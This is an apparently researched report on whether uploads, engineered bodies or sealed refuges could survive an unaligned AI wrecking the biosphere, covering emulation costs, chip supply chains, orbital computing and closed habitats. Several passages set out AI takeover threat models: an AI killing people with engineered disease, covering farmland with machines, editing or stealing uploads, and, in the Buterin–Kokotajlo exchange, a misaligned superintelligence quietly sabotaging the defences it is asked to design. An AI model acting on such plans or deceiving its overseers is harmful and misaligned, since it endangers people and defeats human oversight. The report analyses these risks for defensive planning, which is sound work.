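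In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China published a simulation of 86 billion neurons, the scale of a human brain. It ran on 14,012 GPUs, the kind of chip that does most AI computing. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), an earlier version of the work, reports that the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, depending on how often the neurons fired. According to Schons, it covered about five minutes of brain time.

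The team had no human connectome, so it estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. The model had about 600 connections per neuron, which Schons says is five to ten times too few. The model shows that a machine can simulate as many neurons as a person has, although slowly, but it is no closer to being a copy of the scanned researcher than the diary model is to being a copy of the diarist.

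### What a human map would cost

At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. If Schons's $100 million mouse map proves possible, the price falls to about $1.43 per neuron, and a human map would cost about $120 billion. Schons similarly estimates about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for later ones, which could reuse the microscopes.

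Scaling by neuron count understates the task, because technicians have to image the whole brain, including the long branches between its cells. A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, by the figures in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), but only about 1,200 times as many neurons, according to Schons. If cost grows with volume, $100 million for a mouse brain becomes $300 billion for a human one. The $8.6 trillion figure may also be too low for today's methods, since it uses a price from small animals. At the rodent proofreading price of $1,000 per neuron, the cost would be $86 trillion.

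The price of scanning a human brain could also fall much further. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a scan could cost about $4 billion if engineers combined the best current way of expanding tissue with much faster microscopes, but nobody has built this combination yet.

All these sums cover only a wiring map. They leave out recordings of activity, the extra rounds of chemical staining that show which molecules sit at each connection, and the research needed to learn how connections change with experience. According to the LessWrong essay, that research might take a million laboratory measurements, at about $100 million, or a hundred million measurements, at $5–10 billion, and nobody knows which. The sums also exclude the cost of the computers and of any brains that the project scans badly.

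Research on how neural connections change may matter most for emulating a person. Most existing models keep their connections fixed, so a human emulation built this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. According to the essay, sleep loss and common drugs alter people's learning and moods by disturbing molecular processes that an emulation would have to reproduce accurately. An upload with slightly wrong rules for learning might slowly turn into someone else, or be "effectively drunk or insane" from the start.

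### Would uploads arrive before dangerous AI?

Schons expects that a well-funded project could produce an accurate emulation of a fly or a small fish in three to eight years. If that works, a first mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human figure is lower than the essay's own estimate for mapping a human brain at today's equipment prices, so it must depend on prices continuing to fall. Schons allows for costs up to ten times higher and for the human emulation taking 20 to 50 years longer, which could push the date close to 2100.

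The LessWrong essay predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive much sooner, within 20 years and probably within five to ten, a slow forecast by the standards of the leading AI companies in late 2026. It concludes that human emulation is very unlikely to come first. On these timelines, an AI able to ruin the biosphere could exist a decade or more before the first upload.

The same AI, if it is on the human side, could do the neuroscience. There is already some evidence for this, since AI has removed much of the labour of proofreading, which was the largest item in Wellcome's budget. A more capable system could trace neurons at almost no cost, design better experiments and find ways to simulate cells with less computing power.

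Schons doubts that such gains would multiply through the whole process, because so much of it is handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. The LessWrong essay is more optimistic about AI but finds similar limits. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before researchers can experiment on them. Researchers would then want to scan at least one whole mouse and check that its emulation behaved like a mouse. Preparing a human brain takes several weeks, and scanning it within a year would need about 16,000 microscopes. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers could not go back for an important molecule they had failed to record. The essay estimates that human emulation would take at least six months after AGI if nearly everything went right, and more realistically over a year.

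That is a good reason to doubt that uploads must be decades away, but it still puts them after AGI. Spending more now would hardly change that order. The essay estimates that an extra $100 million spent before AGI would bring uploads forward by about a week, since AI would soon overtake most of the research the money paid for.

How much a year's delay matters depends on whether the first AGI systems are aligned. If they are unaligned and able to attack, uploading comes too late, and there is no trustworthy AI to speed it up. In the more favorable scenario that Rohin Shah described, alignment has mostly worked and a few rogue systems appear later, so a delay of one year or even ten might be acceptable. But the aligned side would have to stop every serious attack in the meantime without help from uploads. It would also need to keep its laboratories running, which requires people and supply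 chains.

A worldwide halt to AI development would give researchers more time to work on emulation. The LessWrong essay calls this the best case for emulation research, but gives only about a 1% chance to a future in which the world agrees on a halt and uploads also prove useful. That estimate covers only the first dangerous period around AGI. The habitat asymmetry could last for as long as people need a living planet, so uploads that came too late for the first crisis might still help in a later one.

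### A few uploads or billions

Early uploads would be extremely expensive to run. The LessWrong essay estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of all its connections in memory. Renting 20,000 chips at current prices would cost about $40,000 an hour, for a mind that thinks at one to five times normal speed. The essay uses a forecast of 100 million such chips in the world by the end of 2027, and 1% of them would be enough to run 50 uploaded people.

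Fifty uploads could fill some roles on the aligned side, but they would be poor value as actors. The essay estimates that their labour would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a skilled human's, and AI would be cheaper than either. Uploads might be kept for a few positions where people insisted on a human mind.

Uploads look more useful as a value source. The essay is sceptical of this too, arguing that language models already contain a rich picture of human values and that researchers can simply interview living people. That is a fair point while people are alive, but the machines would only need a substitute for them if they were not. An upload also wouldn't have to run all the time, because the machines could start it when they had a decision they couldn't make without it. Storing the few petabytes that describe one brain would cost around $1 million a year at current cloud prices, compared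 with about $350 million to run it continuously.

The order in which emulations arrive is a problem for this plan. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains to fill the gaps in the data from each one. A generic emulation might be able to work, and might even be a fair guide to how people in general react, but it would have no memories of a particular life, and nobody would have chosen it to speak for them. Emulating Anna would take an advance beyond the one Schons dates to the late 2040s.

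Protecting people is a much larger task, because each of them would need a scan and hardware to run on. Leaving aside how fast anyone could scan them and whether an upload is the same person as the original, eight billion uploads at 20,000 chips each would need 160 trillion chips, 1.6 million times the number forecast for the end of 2027. Emulations may come to need far fewer chips. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations per second might be enough to match what a brain does, which is about 15 chips by the essay's estimate. At that rate, eight billion people would still need 120 billion chips.

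## What would digital people depend on instead of the biosphere?

Uploads would run on chips, which need electricity, cooling and eventually replacement. Christiano suggested that relying on such infrastructure could be worse than relying on ecosystems, and in one way it clearly is. A burnt forest grows back without help, though it may take a century, whereas a chip factory that loses its staff cannot restart itself. But infrastructure may be easier to defend than an ecosystem, because people can bury a power station, guard it or build a second one, and they cannot build a second climate. This depends on someone maintaining the infrastructure, which for now means living people who need food and air.

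### From the quartz mine to the server room

Nvidia rates its H100 chip at up to 700 watts, so the 20,000 chips that one early upload might need would draw up to 14 megawatts, about as much as 11,000 American homes. Almost all of that power ends up as heat, which many data centres remove by evaporating water. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) puts the cooling needs of the largest data centres at millions of gallons a day. Today's computers therefore still depend partly on the biosphere.

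The chips that digital people would run on come from a long chain of mines, refineries and factories. Globaia's *AI chain*, an interactive map, marks about 400 places the AI industry depends on, along with the undersea cables that carry about 99% of international internet traffic. Some steps in the chain depend heavily on one country. According to the IMF, China refines 80–90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths, and in 2023 it restricted exports of gallium, a metal for which data centres could soon account for more than a tenth of demand.

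People work at every step. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* says that wiring, cooling and commissioning a data centre requires electricians, pipefitters and welders. Once it is running, technicians replace failed chips by hand. Nobody seems to have counted how many people the whole chain needs. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI research organisation METR guessed that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems going. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, didn't dispute the figure.

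### Could the chain run without people?

In January 2026, Cotra proposed that an AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to repair the power stations, mine the quartz, etch the chips and build more robots. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Uploads could depend on the same industry.

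Lee expects self-sufficiency to take much longer. He gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Part of the disagreement is about robots' bodies. Lee doubts that robot hands are good enough, and he thinks durability is a bigger problem, since a human body can work for decades while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains, which are improving quickly.

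Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supports Cotra's point about hands. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so fairly crude hardware can do skilled work if something competent controls it. This is a weaker answer to the point about durability. An elbow motor that wears out in a week is a nuisance in a factory with a human mechanic, but without the mechanic, another robot with the same problem has to do the repair.

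Lee's other worry is about knowledge that nobody has written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and suspects that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on these jobs, because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. An engineered plague would be close to Lee's scenario, so Cotra's first reply works only if the training is finished before the plague arrives.

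Binder, who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates from American data on what each industry buys from the others that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. But the factories and machines for such an economy don't exist yet. If AGI arrived today, electricity generation in Binder's model would take about four years to double, while robot production would climb from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. On that estimate, self-running industry and the first uploads could arrive at roughly the same time, a few years after AGI.

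An industry that is 95% automated still stops if everyone who does the other 5% is dead. Lee expects automation to stall at this level, with machines doing 95–99% of a job and a person doing the rest. Binder is fairly relaxed about jobs that resist automation, based on a good argument about growth that doesn't apply to survival. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

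A smaller workforce would help even if it never reached zero. A few thousand essential workers could perhaps live in sealed shelters, but tens of millions could not. Cotra suggested that a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces might be enough, with AI telling them what to do. Lee thinks the number would be far higher because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. For example, a mine in Chile might need someone on site to clear a blockage.

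### Habitat loss as a data centre would experience it

Each kind of habitat loss could reach a digital mind by damaging its equipment or by killing the people who look after it.

| Kind of loss | Effect on the equipment | Effect through the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | None | Fast and severe, as crews die or stay at home |
| Collapse of crops and ecosystems | Very little | Severe once food stores run out |
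| Loss of sunlight | Less solar power; nuclear and gas plants still work | Severe, as harvests fail |
| Extreme heat or unbreathable air | Harder cooling and less efficient power plants | Severe wherever work is outdoors |
| Industrial use of the surface | Depends on who controls the land and the power | Severe, as people lose farms and homes |

With today's workforce, all five would eventually shut down the uploads. A solar farm with batteries might power a few servers for years after the last engineer died, but a gas plant would stop when its fuel ran out, and no one would be making new chips for the servers in either case.

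If robots did all the work, plague and famine would hardly affect a digital mind, but darkness and heat would still affect both it and an attacking AI on the same planet. Cotra expects that a self-sufficient AI population might have to cope with heating and pollution from its own factories.

Robots don't solve the problem of industrial use of the surface. Digital people would no longer need air and food, which machines don't use, but they would compete with machines for chips and power. An unaligned AI covering farmland with solar panels has no use for the farmers, but it could use the 20,000 chips and 14 megawatts that run a digital person.

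### Storms, pulses and a few big bombs

Some dangers are much worse for digital people than for biological ones. Cotra mentions geomagnetic storms, which begin with eruptions on the Sun and drive strong currents through long power lines. One storm blacked out most of Quebec for about nine hours in March 1989. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can have a similar effect and also sends out a pulse that damages electronics directly. Starfish Prime, an American test over the Pacific in 1962, put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

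Biological people can survive a blackout, at least until food and water run short, but an upload stops as soon as it loses power. If its storage is intact, somebody can restart it when the power returns. Until then it can't act, which would be a disadvantage in a war.

The safety of digital people would also depend on where their computers are. Economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* imagines uploads living together in a few giant cities. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* objects that this would leave them extremely vulnerable in war, since a few big bombs could kill the entire population. The eight billion biological people are spread across every continent, too widely for any bomb to come close to reaching them all.

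The faster uploads think, the more reason they would have to live close together. A signal takes nearly a tenth of a second to travel from London to Sydney by optical fibre. An upload thinking at five times normal speed would experience that delay as about half a second, which is irritating but tolerable. At a thousand times normal speed, it would feel like a minute and a half, and friends would want to live in the same building. The early uploads described in the LessWrong essay would be much slower than that, so they could spread out.

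Digital people could prepare for bombing by keeping copies of themselves elsewhere, as Forethought proposed for stored values. A backup takes far fewer resources to maintain than a running mind, but it can't run itself, so it helps only if somebody still has working hardware and a reason to load it.

Spreading copies around also gives less protection than their number suggests. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, gives a formula for fleets of computing satellites that fits this problem well:

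λ_eff = λ + φλ_dom

Here λ is the yearly rate at which single satellites fail on their own, λ_dom is the yearly rate of events that hit a whole group at once, and φ is the share of total capacity that such an event removes. Suppose a thousand data centres each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, but all run the same operating system, and once every 50 years someone finds a flaw that disables them all. The effective rate is then 1% plus 2%, or 3%. Building another thousand identical centres leaves it at 3%. To lower it, the builders would need to use different software, keys and suppliers across the centres, so that no single flaw could disable every centre.

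### Intruders and stolen copies

An attacker may be able to change an upload's mind just by breaking into the computer it runs on, whereas they would have to persuade, bribe or frighten a biological person. A skilled intruder could make an upload a little more trusting or a little less fond of its allies, and the upload might sincerely report that it felt fine. If the upload's wishes set the goals of the aligned side, changing those wishes would help the attacker more than destroying the computer.

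Stealing a copy of a digital person could be just as useful to an attacker. The theft leaves the original untouched, so nobody may notice it. The thief could question the copy for secrets, or try a thousand versions of a threat on it, restarting the copy after each attempt, until one worked. That version would probably work on the original too.

This weakens the case for backups somewhat, since every extra copy is one more that could be stolen. Encryption helps protect stored copies, and the owners could split the key between several sites so that a thief would have to break into more than one. But if they lost too many of those sites, they could no longer decrypt the copies and would lose the person. Encryption protects a mind least while it is running, because the machine that runs it has to be able to read it. Unaligned AI has the same weakness, since it could also be copied, edited and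 studied. This favors whichever side is better at hacking.

### Would leaving Earth help?

If digital minds could live in orbit, none of the five kinds of habitat loss would damage their equipment. Satellites do not catch diseases or need rain, and they would stay in sunlight even if soot darkened the sky below them.

In late November 2026, the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites (Digital Journal, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). A few days later, Nvidia announced a computing platform for SpaceX's Starmind satellites (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026). Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600 satellites of its own (*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, 2026).

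The AI hardware launched into orbit so far is tiny. The start-up Starcloud put a single H100 chip into orbit in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it. Google launched a refrigerator-sized test satellite with four of its own AI chips on 1 October 2026. Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reported that these chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to shut down to cool. Starcloud's next satellite, due in January 2027, should generate about 8 kilowatts, according to the Russian article *Nvidia вложилась в Starcloud* (2026). Powering one early upload would take 1,750 satellites of that size.

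If Carlsmith's much lower estimate of the brain's computing power is right, 15 chips might be enough to run one person. They would draw about 10 kilowatts, so a slightly larger satellite could hold them. Most conclusions about digital people living in orbit depend on which of these estimates is closer.

On Earth, air and water carry heat away from a chip, but a satellite in a vacuum can only radiate it. Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that each megawatt of computing needs about 2,500 square metres of radiator and 5,640 square metres of solar panel. A 14-megawatt upload would therefore need about five football pitches of radiator and eleven of solar panel.

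**Launch.** Turyshev puts the total mass at 34–59 kilograms per kilowatt, which makes 480–830 tonnes for the same upload. Elon Musk made a far more optimistic assumption of 100 kilowatts per ton, or about 10 kilograms per kilowatt, in a statement quoted in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). That is about a third of what Turyshev allows for the panels, batteries and radiators alone. Launching Turyshev's upload into orbit would cost about $700 million to $2.4 billion, excluding the cost of the chips and spacecraft, at the current launch prices of $1,500–2,900 per kilogram given in The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*.

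Google's engineers think launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this would take about 180 launches a year of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Starship reached orbit in September 2026, though Asianet Newsable's *Stocktwits Space Race Weekly* reported that an engine shutdown cut a planned ten-hour mission to about three hours. If one type of rocket had to stop flying, few others could take over. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, noted that a Vulcan rocket failed in November and that Vulcan might not fly again for months, at a time when Falcon 9 launches from Florida had also paused.

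Agüera y Arcas and colleagues fired a proton beam at Google's chips and found no permanent failures at the radiation dose expected over five years in orbit. The beam did cause silent errors, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without warning. At the measured rate, a chip in orbit would make about nine of these a year. That seems acceptable for a chatbot, but an upload running on 20,000 such chips would have nearly 500 a day. Many would probably do no harm, since real brains are noisy too. But an error that altered a stored connection might be permanent, and nobody has tested how many of those a mind could tolerate.

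Digital people running on satellites would depend on launches from Earth to replace failed hardware. Musk said that orbital computing would have "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs", which is true in the sense that nobody will go up to repair the satellites. Google's engineers suggest launching spare capacity, and Turyshev's model replaces dead satellites with new ones from Earth. In Turyshev's examples, 10% or 20% of satellites fail each year. Those losses only raise the cost if launches are regular, but if launches stopped, half the fleet would be gone in about seven years at the lower rate and three and a half at the higher one. Low orbits also decay, and Google's satellite will burn up within about six years.

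A colony in low orbit would therefore be a good place to wait out a short disaster on the ground, but not a long one. It would still depend on mines, chip factories and launch sites on Earth, and on whoever ran them. It would also be easy to see and hard to defend. Radiation from Starfish Prime crippled several satellites, and an unaligned AI with a rocket could do the same. To become independent of Earth, digital people would need to mine and manufacture in space, which nobody has done on a useful scale.

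### Sharing a habitat with the attacker

Once uploads had industry that ran without living workers, they and an unaligned AI would need much the same things. If the AI wrecked the world's power grids or chip factories, it would damage its own habitat too, and the aligned side could threaten to do the same in return. This would restore some of the symmetry that Taylor's proof requires, at least between the machines on each side.

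AI would still have an advantage over digital people. An AI system needs far fewer than 20,000 chips, and it can reduce its hardware needs further by training a smaller model to replace itself, which Cotra expects a self-sufficient AI population to do early on. The AI loses nothing it cares about if the smaller model has the same goal, whereas an upload squeezed onto a tenth of the hardware might no longer be the same person. The AI could therefore probably hold out longer in a long siege with little power.

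Timing also limits what uploading can do. An AI that killed everyone before it could manage without human workers would also destroy itself. According to The Sociable, RAND, an American think tank, lists the ability to operate without human maintainers among the things an AI would need to cause human extinction. Cotra warns that AI might still take over the world while depending on people for some physical work. But as long as machines need millions of human workers, an attacking AI has a selfish reason to keep much of humanity alive.

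Fully automated industry removes that reason, and it is also what uploads would need to survive without a biosphere. The same robots would free both sides at about the same time. Digital people would benefit only if the aligned side controlled enough of the mines, factories and power stations. If the unaligned AI controlled them, the uploads would depend on it for electricity.

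## How far can living bodies be freed from the biosphere?

Uploads would need chips and power instead of air and food. People who stayed biological would still need air and food. Engineers could try to change human bodies to need less, or build shelters that supplied what people needed.

### What one person uses in a day

Ewert and Stromgren (2019), in *Astronaut Mass Balance for Long Duration Missions*, calculated that an 82-kilogram astronaut who exercises for 90 minutes a day needs about 0.89 kg of oxygen, 2.79 kg of drinking water and 0.5 kg of water for preparing food each day. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) gives a standard of 3,035 kilocalories of food a day on average. An older NASA list, reproduced in the National Space Society's *Regenerative Life Support*, puts a day's food at 0.62 kg of dry weight.

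Without recycling, one person needs about 325 kg of oxygen, 1.2 tonnes of water and 230 kg of dry food a year. Showers, laundry and dishes add far more, bringing the total in the older list to 31 kg a day. Something also has to remove the roughly 1 kg of carbon dioxide the person breathes out each day, because the gas is poisonous when it builds up.

### Tougher bodies

Most of the work on tougher bodies has been about radiation. Tardigrades, animals less than a millimetre long, can survive 5,000 gray of it, while 5 gray often kills a person who gets no medical care. In 2016, researchers at the University of Tokyo found a tardigrade protein, Dsup (short for "damage suppressor"), that binds to DNA and helps protect it. According to *Antioxidant Defense in the Toughest Animals on the Earth*, human kidney cells with the gene for Dsup had up to 40% less DNA damage from X-rays.

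Dsup also protects yeast, fly, rice and tobacco cells. But *Insights into Tardigrade Damage-Suppression Protein, Dsup* (Woodward and Washington, 2026) cites a report that Dsup broke DNA in unirradiated human neurons, for reasons that are still unclear. *Expression of tardigrade intrinsically disordered proteins in C. elegans* reports that Dsup and similar proteins had mixed effects on ageing and stress in worms.

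Researchers have also tried using Dsup in mice to protect healthy tissue during cancer treatment. They injected the genetic instructions for the protein into the mouth or rectum about six hours before a dose of radiation. In the rectal group, this roughly halved DNA breaks, according to ScienceAlert's *Tardigrade protein could soon make cancer patients more radiation proof*. The protection stayed near the injection site, and NIH's *Tiny tardigrades may hold clues to cancer care* (2025) reports that the protein had almost disappeared after four days. Brief, local protection suits a cancer patient, but a person living with constant radiation would need protection throughout the body and all the time.

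Christopher Mason, a geneticist at Weill Cornell Medicine, wants to go much further. The Irish Times' *Going to other planets is a moral duty* describes his plan as a ten-phase, 500-year programme to re-engineer the human genome for life in space. The contents page of Mason's *The Next 500 Years* (2021) dates long-term trials of human and cellular engineering to 2041–2100. Mason told DW, in *Our next 500 years on Mars start here* (2021), that tardigrade genes can raise radiation resistance by about 80%. If that meant people could survive an 80% larger dose, the 5 gray would become 9, still far below a tardigrade's 5,000.

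Radiation is also much less relevant to most of this report than to Mason, who is thinking about Mars. None of the five kinds of habitat loss kills mainly by radiation, although a nuclear war that darkened the sky would leave fallout too.

Some of Mason's other ideas are more promising. People can't make vitamin C or several of the amino acids they need, and he imagines restoring those abilities. That would let people live on a much narrower diet, which would help in a refuge with only a few kinds of food. But vitamins don't supply energy, so each person would still need 3,000 kilocalories a day.

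Science Friday's *Christopher Mason* page raises the possibility of getting that energy from photosynthetic skin. An adult has about two square metres of skin, and only part of it can face the light at once. The best closed habitat so far used 30 square metres of crops per person, under bright lamps, and still didn't grow all the food. Photosynthetic skin might supply a little energy on a sunny day, but it would be useless under a darkened sky.

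Stronger immune systems would help more, since engineered disease is one of the five losses. Doctors already treat some cancers with engineered immune cells, and Mason sees his programme as an extension of such therapies. But resistance to every known virus would not protect a person from unbreathable air or a failed harvest.

Artificial organs do no better on this test. A mechanical heart pumps blood that still needs oxygen, and an artificial lung moves oxygen into the blood but doesn't make any. A four-hour session of kidney dialysis uses about 120 litres of treated water, more than the astronaut would drink in a month. These devices also need power and spare parts.

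The extreme case would be a living brain in a machine body. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while the astronaut's food supplies about 147 watts on average, so the need for food and oxygen might fall by more than 80%. Nobody knows how to keep a human brain alive this way for long. If someone learned how, these people would still need a refuge, but it could support about seven of them on the food one ordinary person eats.

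### Sealed habitats

People have already lived in sealed artificial habitats for a year or more. Eight people lived in Biosphere 2, a set of giant greenhouses in Arizona that contained a farm and a small rainforest and ocean. Two groups of four volunteers took turns living in Lunar Palace 1, a much smaller habitat at Beihang University in Beijing, where crops grew under lamps.

| | Biosphere 2 | Lunar Palace 1 |
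|---|---|---|
| Crew | 8 | 4 at a time |
| Duration | Two years, 1991–93 | 370 days, 2017–18 |
| Volume of air | 200,000 m³ | 500 m³ |
| Air exchanged with the outside | Under 10% a year | About 15% a year |
| Oxygen | Fell from 20.9% to 14.4% | Fully recycled |
| Food grown inside | Over 80% | 73% by dry weight |
| Supplies from outside | Electricity, heating, cooling, sunlight, extra oxygen | Electricity, the rest of the food |

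Biosphere 2's designers aimed to grow all the crew's food, according to Allen and Nelson (1999), but keeping the air breathable proved harder. Dempster (2008) explains in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* that soil microbes used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. The plants could in principle have turned the microbes' carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but bare concrete inside the building absorbed much of the carbon dioxide first. After about 16 months, the operators had to pump in oxygen to protect the crew's health.

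The lost oxygen weighed roughly 15 tonnes, more than four times what eight astronauts would breathe in the same period.

Dempster also calculated that a leak of just 1% of the air per day would have hidden the problem, because fresh air would have kept replenishing the oxygen. A slightly leaky refuge could therefore pass years of tests, then start to fail once the outside air became dangerous and the occupants sealed it properly.

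Lunar Palace 1 had a better record. It recycled all its oxygen and water and 98.2% of its materials overall, and mealworms fed on plant waste gave the crew some of their protein. But a small habitat has little room for error. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* reports that in an earlier 105-day trial, 69 square metres of plants could keep up with the carbon dioxide from one man and two women, but not from three men.

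During the long trial, the team cut the power for up to four hours, and carbon dioxide rose by about 250 to 310 parts per million an hour. From its average level, it would have passed NASA's limit for the International Space Station in roughly 14 hours, so a refuge like this needs very reliable electricity.

The space station recycles most of its air and water with machines instead of plants. In Ewert and Stromgren's theoretical balance, such a system recovers 5.33 kg of water per person per day, slightly more than the 5.03 kg the crew needs. In practice, leaks, experiments and broken equipment use up the surplus, and the station still needs water from Earth, as well as nearly all its food.

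No crew has lived in a closed habitat like Biosphere 2 for more than two years without a break, and research has been patchy. *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics* describes how the United States dropped its programme and China then built on the published plans. A well-funded effort could probably do much better, but showing that a refuge could run for decades would take decades unless engineers found a convincing way to test it faster.

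### Food without sunlight

Crops grown under lamps need a lot of electricity. At the light levels in Lunar Palace 1, efficient modern lamps would draw about 5 kilowatts per person. The planted area is also hard to shrink much. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* describes a 528-square-metre greenhouse design for 18 astronauts, or about 29 square metres each.

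Bacteria can make food with much less power. Electricity splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and certain bacteria grow on the hydrogen, carbon dioxide and a few minerals. If a factory turned a fifth of its electricity into edible energy, one person's food would take about 735 watts, roughly the rated power of a single H100 chip. The 14 megawatts for one early upload could feed about 19,000 people. Surviving in a biological body may take far less power than surviving as an upload, at least until emulations need far fewer chips.

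The Finnish company Solar Foods has a factory designed to make 160 tonnes of protein-rich powder from bacteria each year. By dry weight, that would feed about 700 people, although nobody could live on the powder alone. Feeding the whole world at the same rate would take about 11 million such factories and nearly twice the electricity the world now generates. Growing crops under lamps instead would take more than ten times as much electricity.

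Those totals are out of reach today. But if an automated economy doubled every year, as Binder's estimates suggest it could, it would grow tenfold in less than four years. Protecting everyone might then depend on whether somebody chose to pay for it.

If sunlight were lost, people could still get food from sources other than factories. David Denkenberger, who discusses the causes of global starvation in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), has spent years studying ways to feed people after such a disaster, including growing seaweed, turning wood into sugar and moving hardy crops to places that stay warm enough. These methods could feed far more people than sealed refuges, but they need a working ocean, forest or farm, so they would not help much if the rest of the biosphere were gone too.

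### Can ordinary buildings stop a plague?

Clean air matters more than food or power against an engineered disease. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that defensive technology could make a biological attack much harder. He was responding to a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with diseases that spread unnoticed.

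He suggests filtering and ventilating indoor air and treating it with UVC, a germ-killing ultraviolet light. With automatic tests, people would learn of an infection within hours, and sensors would monitor the environment for unfamiliar viruses. Better vaccines and immune treatments would help anyone the disease still reached.

Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold, quick quarantine threefold and stronger immunity 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold cut. That would stop measles from spreading, since a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. The estimate assumes that the measures work independently and that people follow the quarantine. An attacker could also design a disease to be harder to stop than measles.

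Buterin thinks that a high chance of even partial failure in a biological war could deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. He doesn't claim that people would win such a war easily. His defences would work only if local authorities that the AI doesn't control ran physical security, and if the AI couldn't hack everyone's defences at once or persuade people not to bother with them.

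In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, asked who would build these defences. He agreed that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could prepare countermeasures in time. But if every superintelligence was misaligned, the only systems able to design the defences would be the ones planning the attack. They could fund many impressive projects while neglecting those that would stop them. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, added that a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any that people had thought of.

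Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thought the sabotage might be detectable. A company could ask its AI for the 50 best defences and human experts for another 50. If the AI missed an obviously good defence, that would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that the company's staff would ever agree on what the omission meant. Davidson doubted Kokotajlo's fear that a defender six months behind would be too late, because an attacker would need years to build its physical infrastructure.

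Most of these objections assume that alignment has failed almost everywhere. In Shah's more favourable world, where a few rogue systems appear among many aligned ones, the defenders have trustworthy AI to design filters and sensors, and Buterin's case is much stronger. Even then, effective defences don't help if people install them after the attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, made this point in his reply by asking why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by AI.

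### What could a refuge outlast?

An engineered disease that spreads only between people would eventually run out of hosts. People in a refuge with filtered air and two or three years of stored food could probably outlast it. Each person would need less than a quarter of a tonne of dry food a year, so thousands could shelter this way. If Buterin's measures worked, billions might survive in their own homes.

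A collapse of crops is harder to outlast because it may have no clear end. A refuge would need factory food or indoor farms, with power and spare parts to run them, though it wouldn't need sealed air. Stored food alone would last a few years for most groups that could afford it. A refuge supplied by automated industry could last as long as that industry did.

Soot from a large nuclear war might block much of the sunlight for several years, perhaps a decade. That is short enough for food stores and emergency crops to save many people, if governments prepare and keep trading. These measures might not be enough if an attacker kept replacing the dust that blocked the sun. Biosphere 2 would have failed in the dark because its plants grew in sunlight, while Lunar Palace 1 would have kept working as long as it had electricity.

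In extreme heat or unbreathable air, a refuge would have to supply everything its occupants need, including cooling. People have shown that a refuge can do this for four people for about a year, with electricity and some food from outside. Larger groups and longer stays look possible but are untested. Even then, the occupants would need many of the same power stations and factories as digital people, as well as air, water and food.

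No stockpile of food could outlast a machine takeover of the surface, because mines and solar farms can stay there permanently. Survival would depend on keeping control of enough land and power. An attacker who found a refuge could also threaten it, since its location is fixed.

Mirror life is the hardest case for a refuge. Many of the molecules in living cells could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but nearly all life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators would keep them in check. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try.

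An ordinary plague can die out, but mirror bacteria might persist in soil and water after killing their hosts, so the occupants of a refuge could never be sure when it was safe to leave. Small leaks would also matter much more. Biosphere 2 was very airtight, with flaws equivalent to a hole about 19 millimetres across, yet it still exchanged up to 55 cubic metres of air with the outside each day, about as much as five people breathe.

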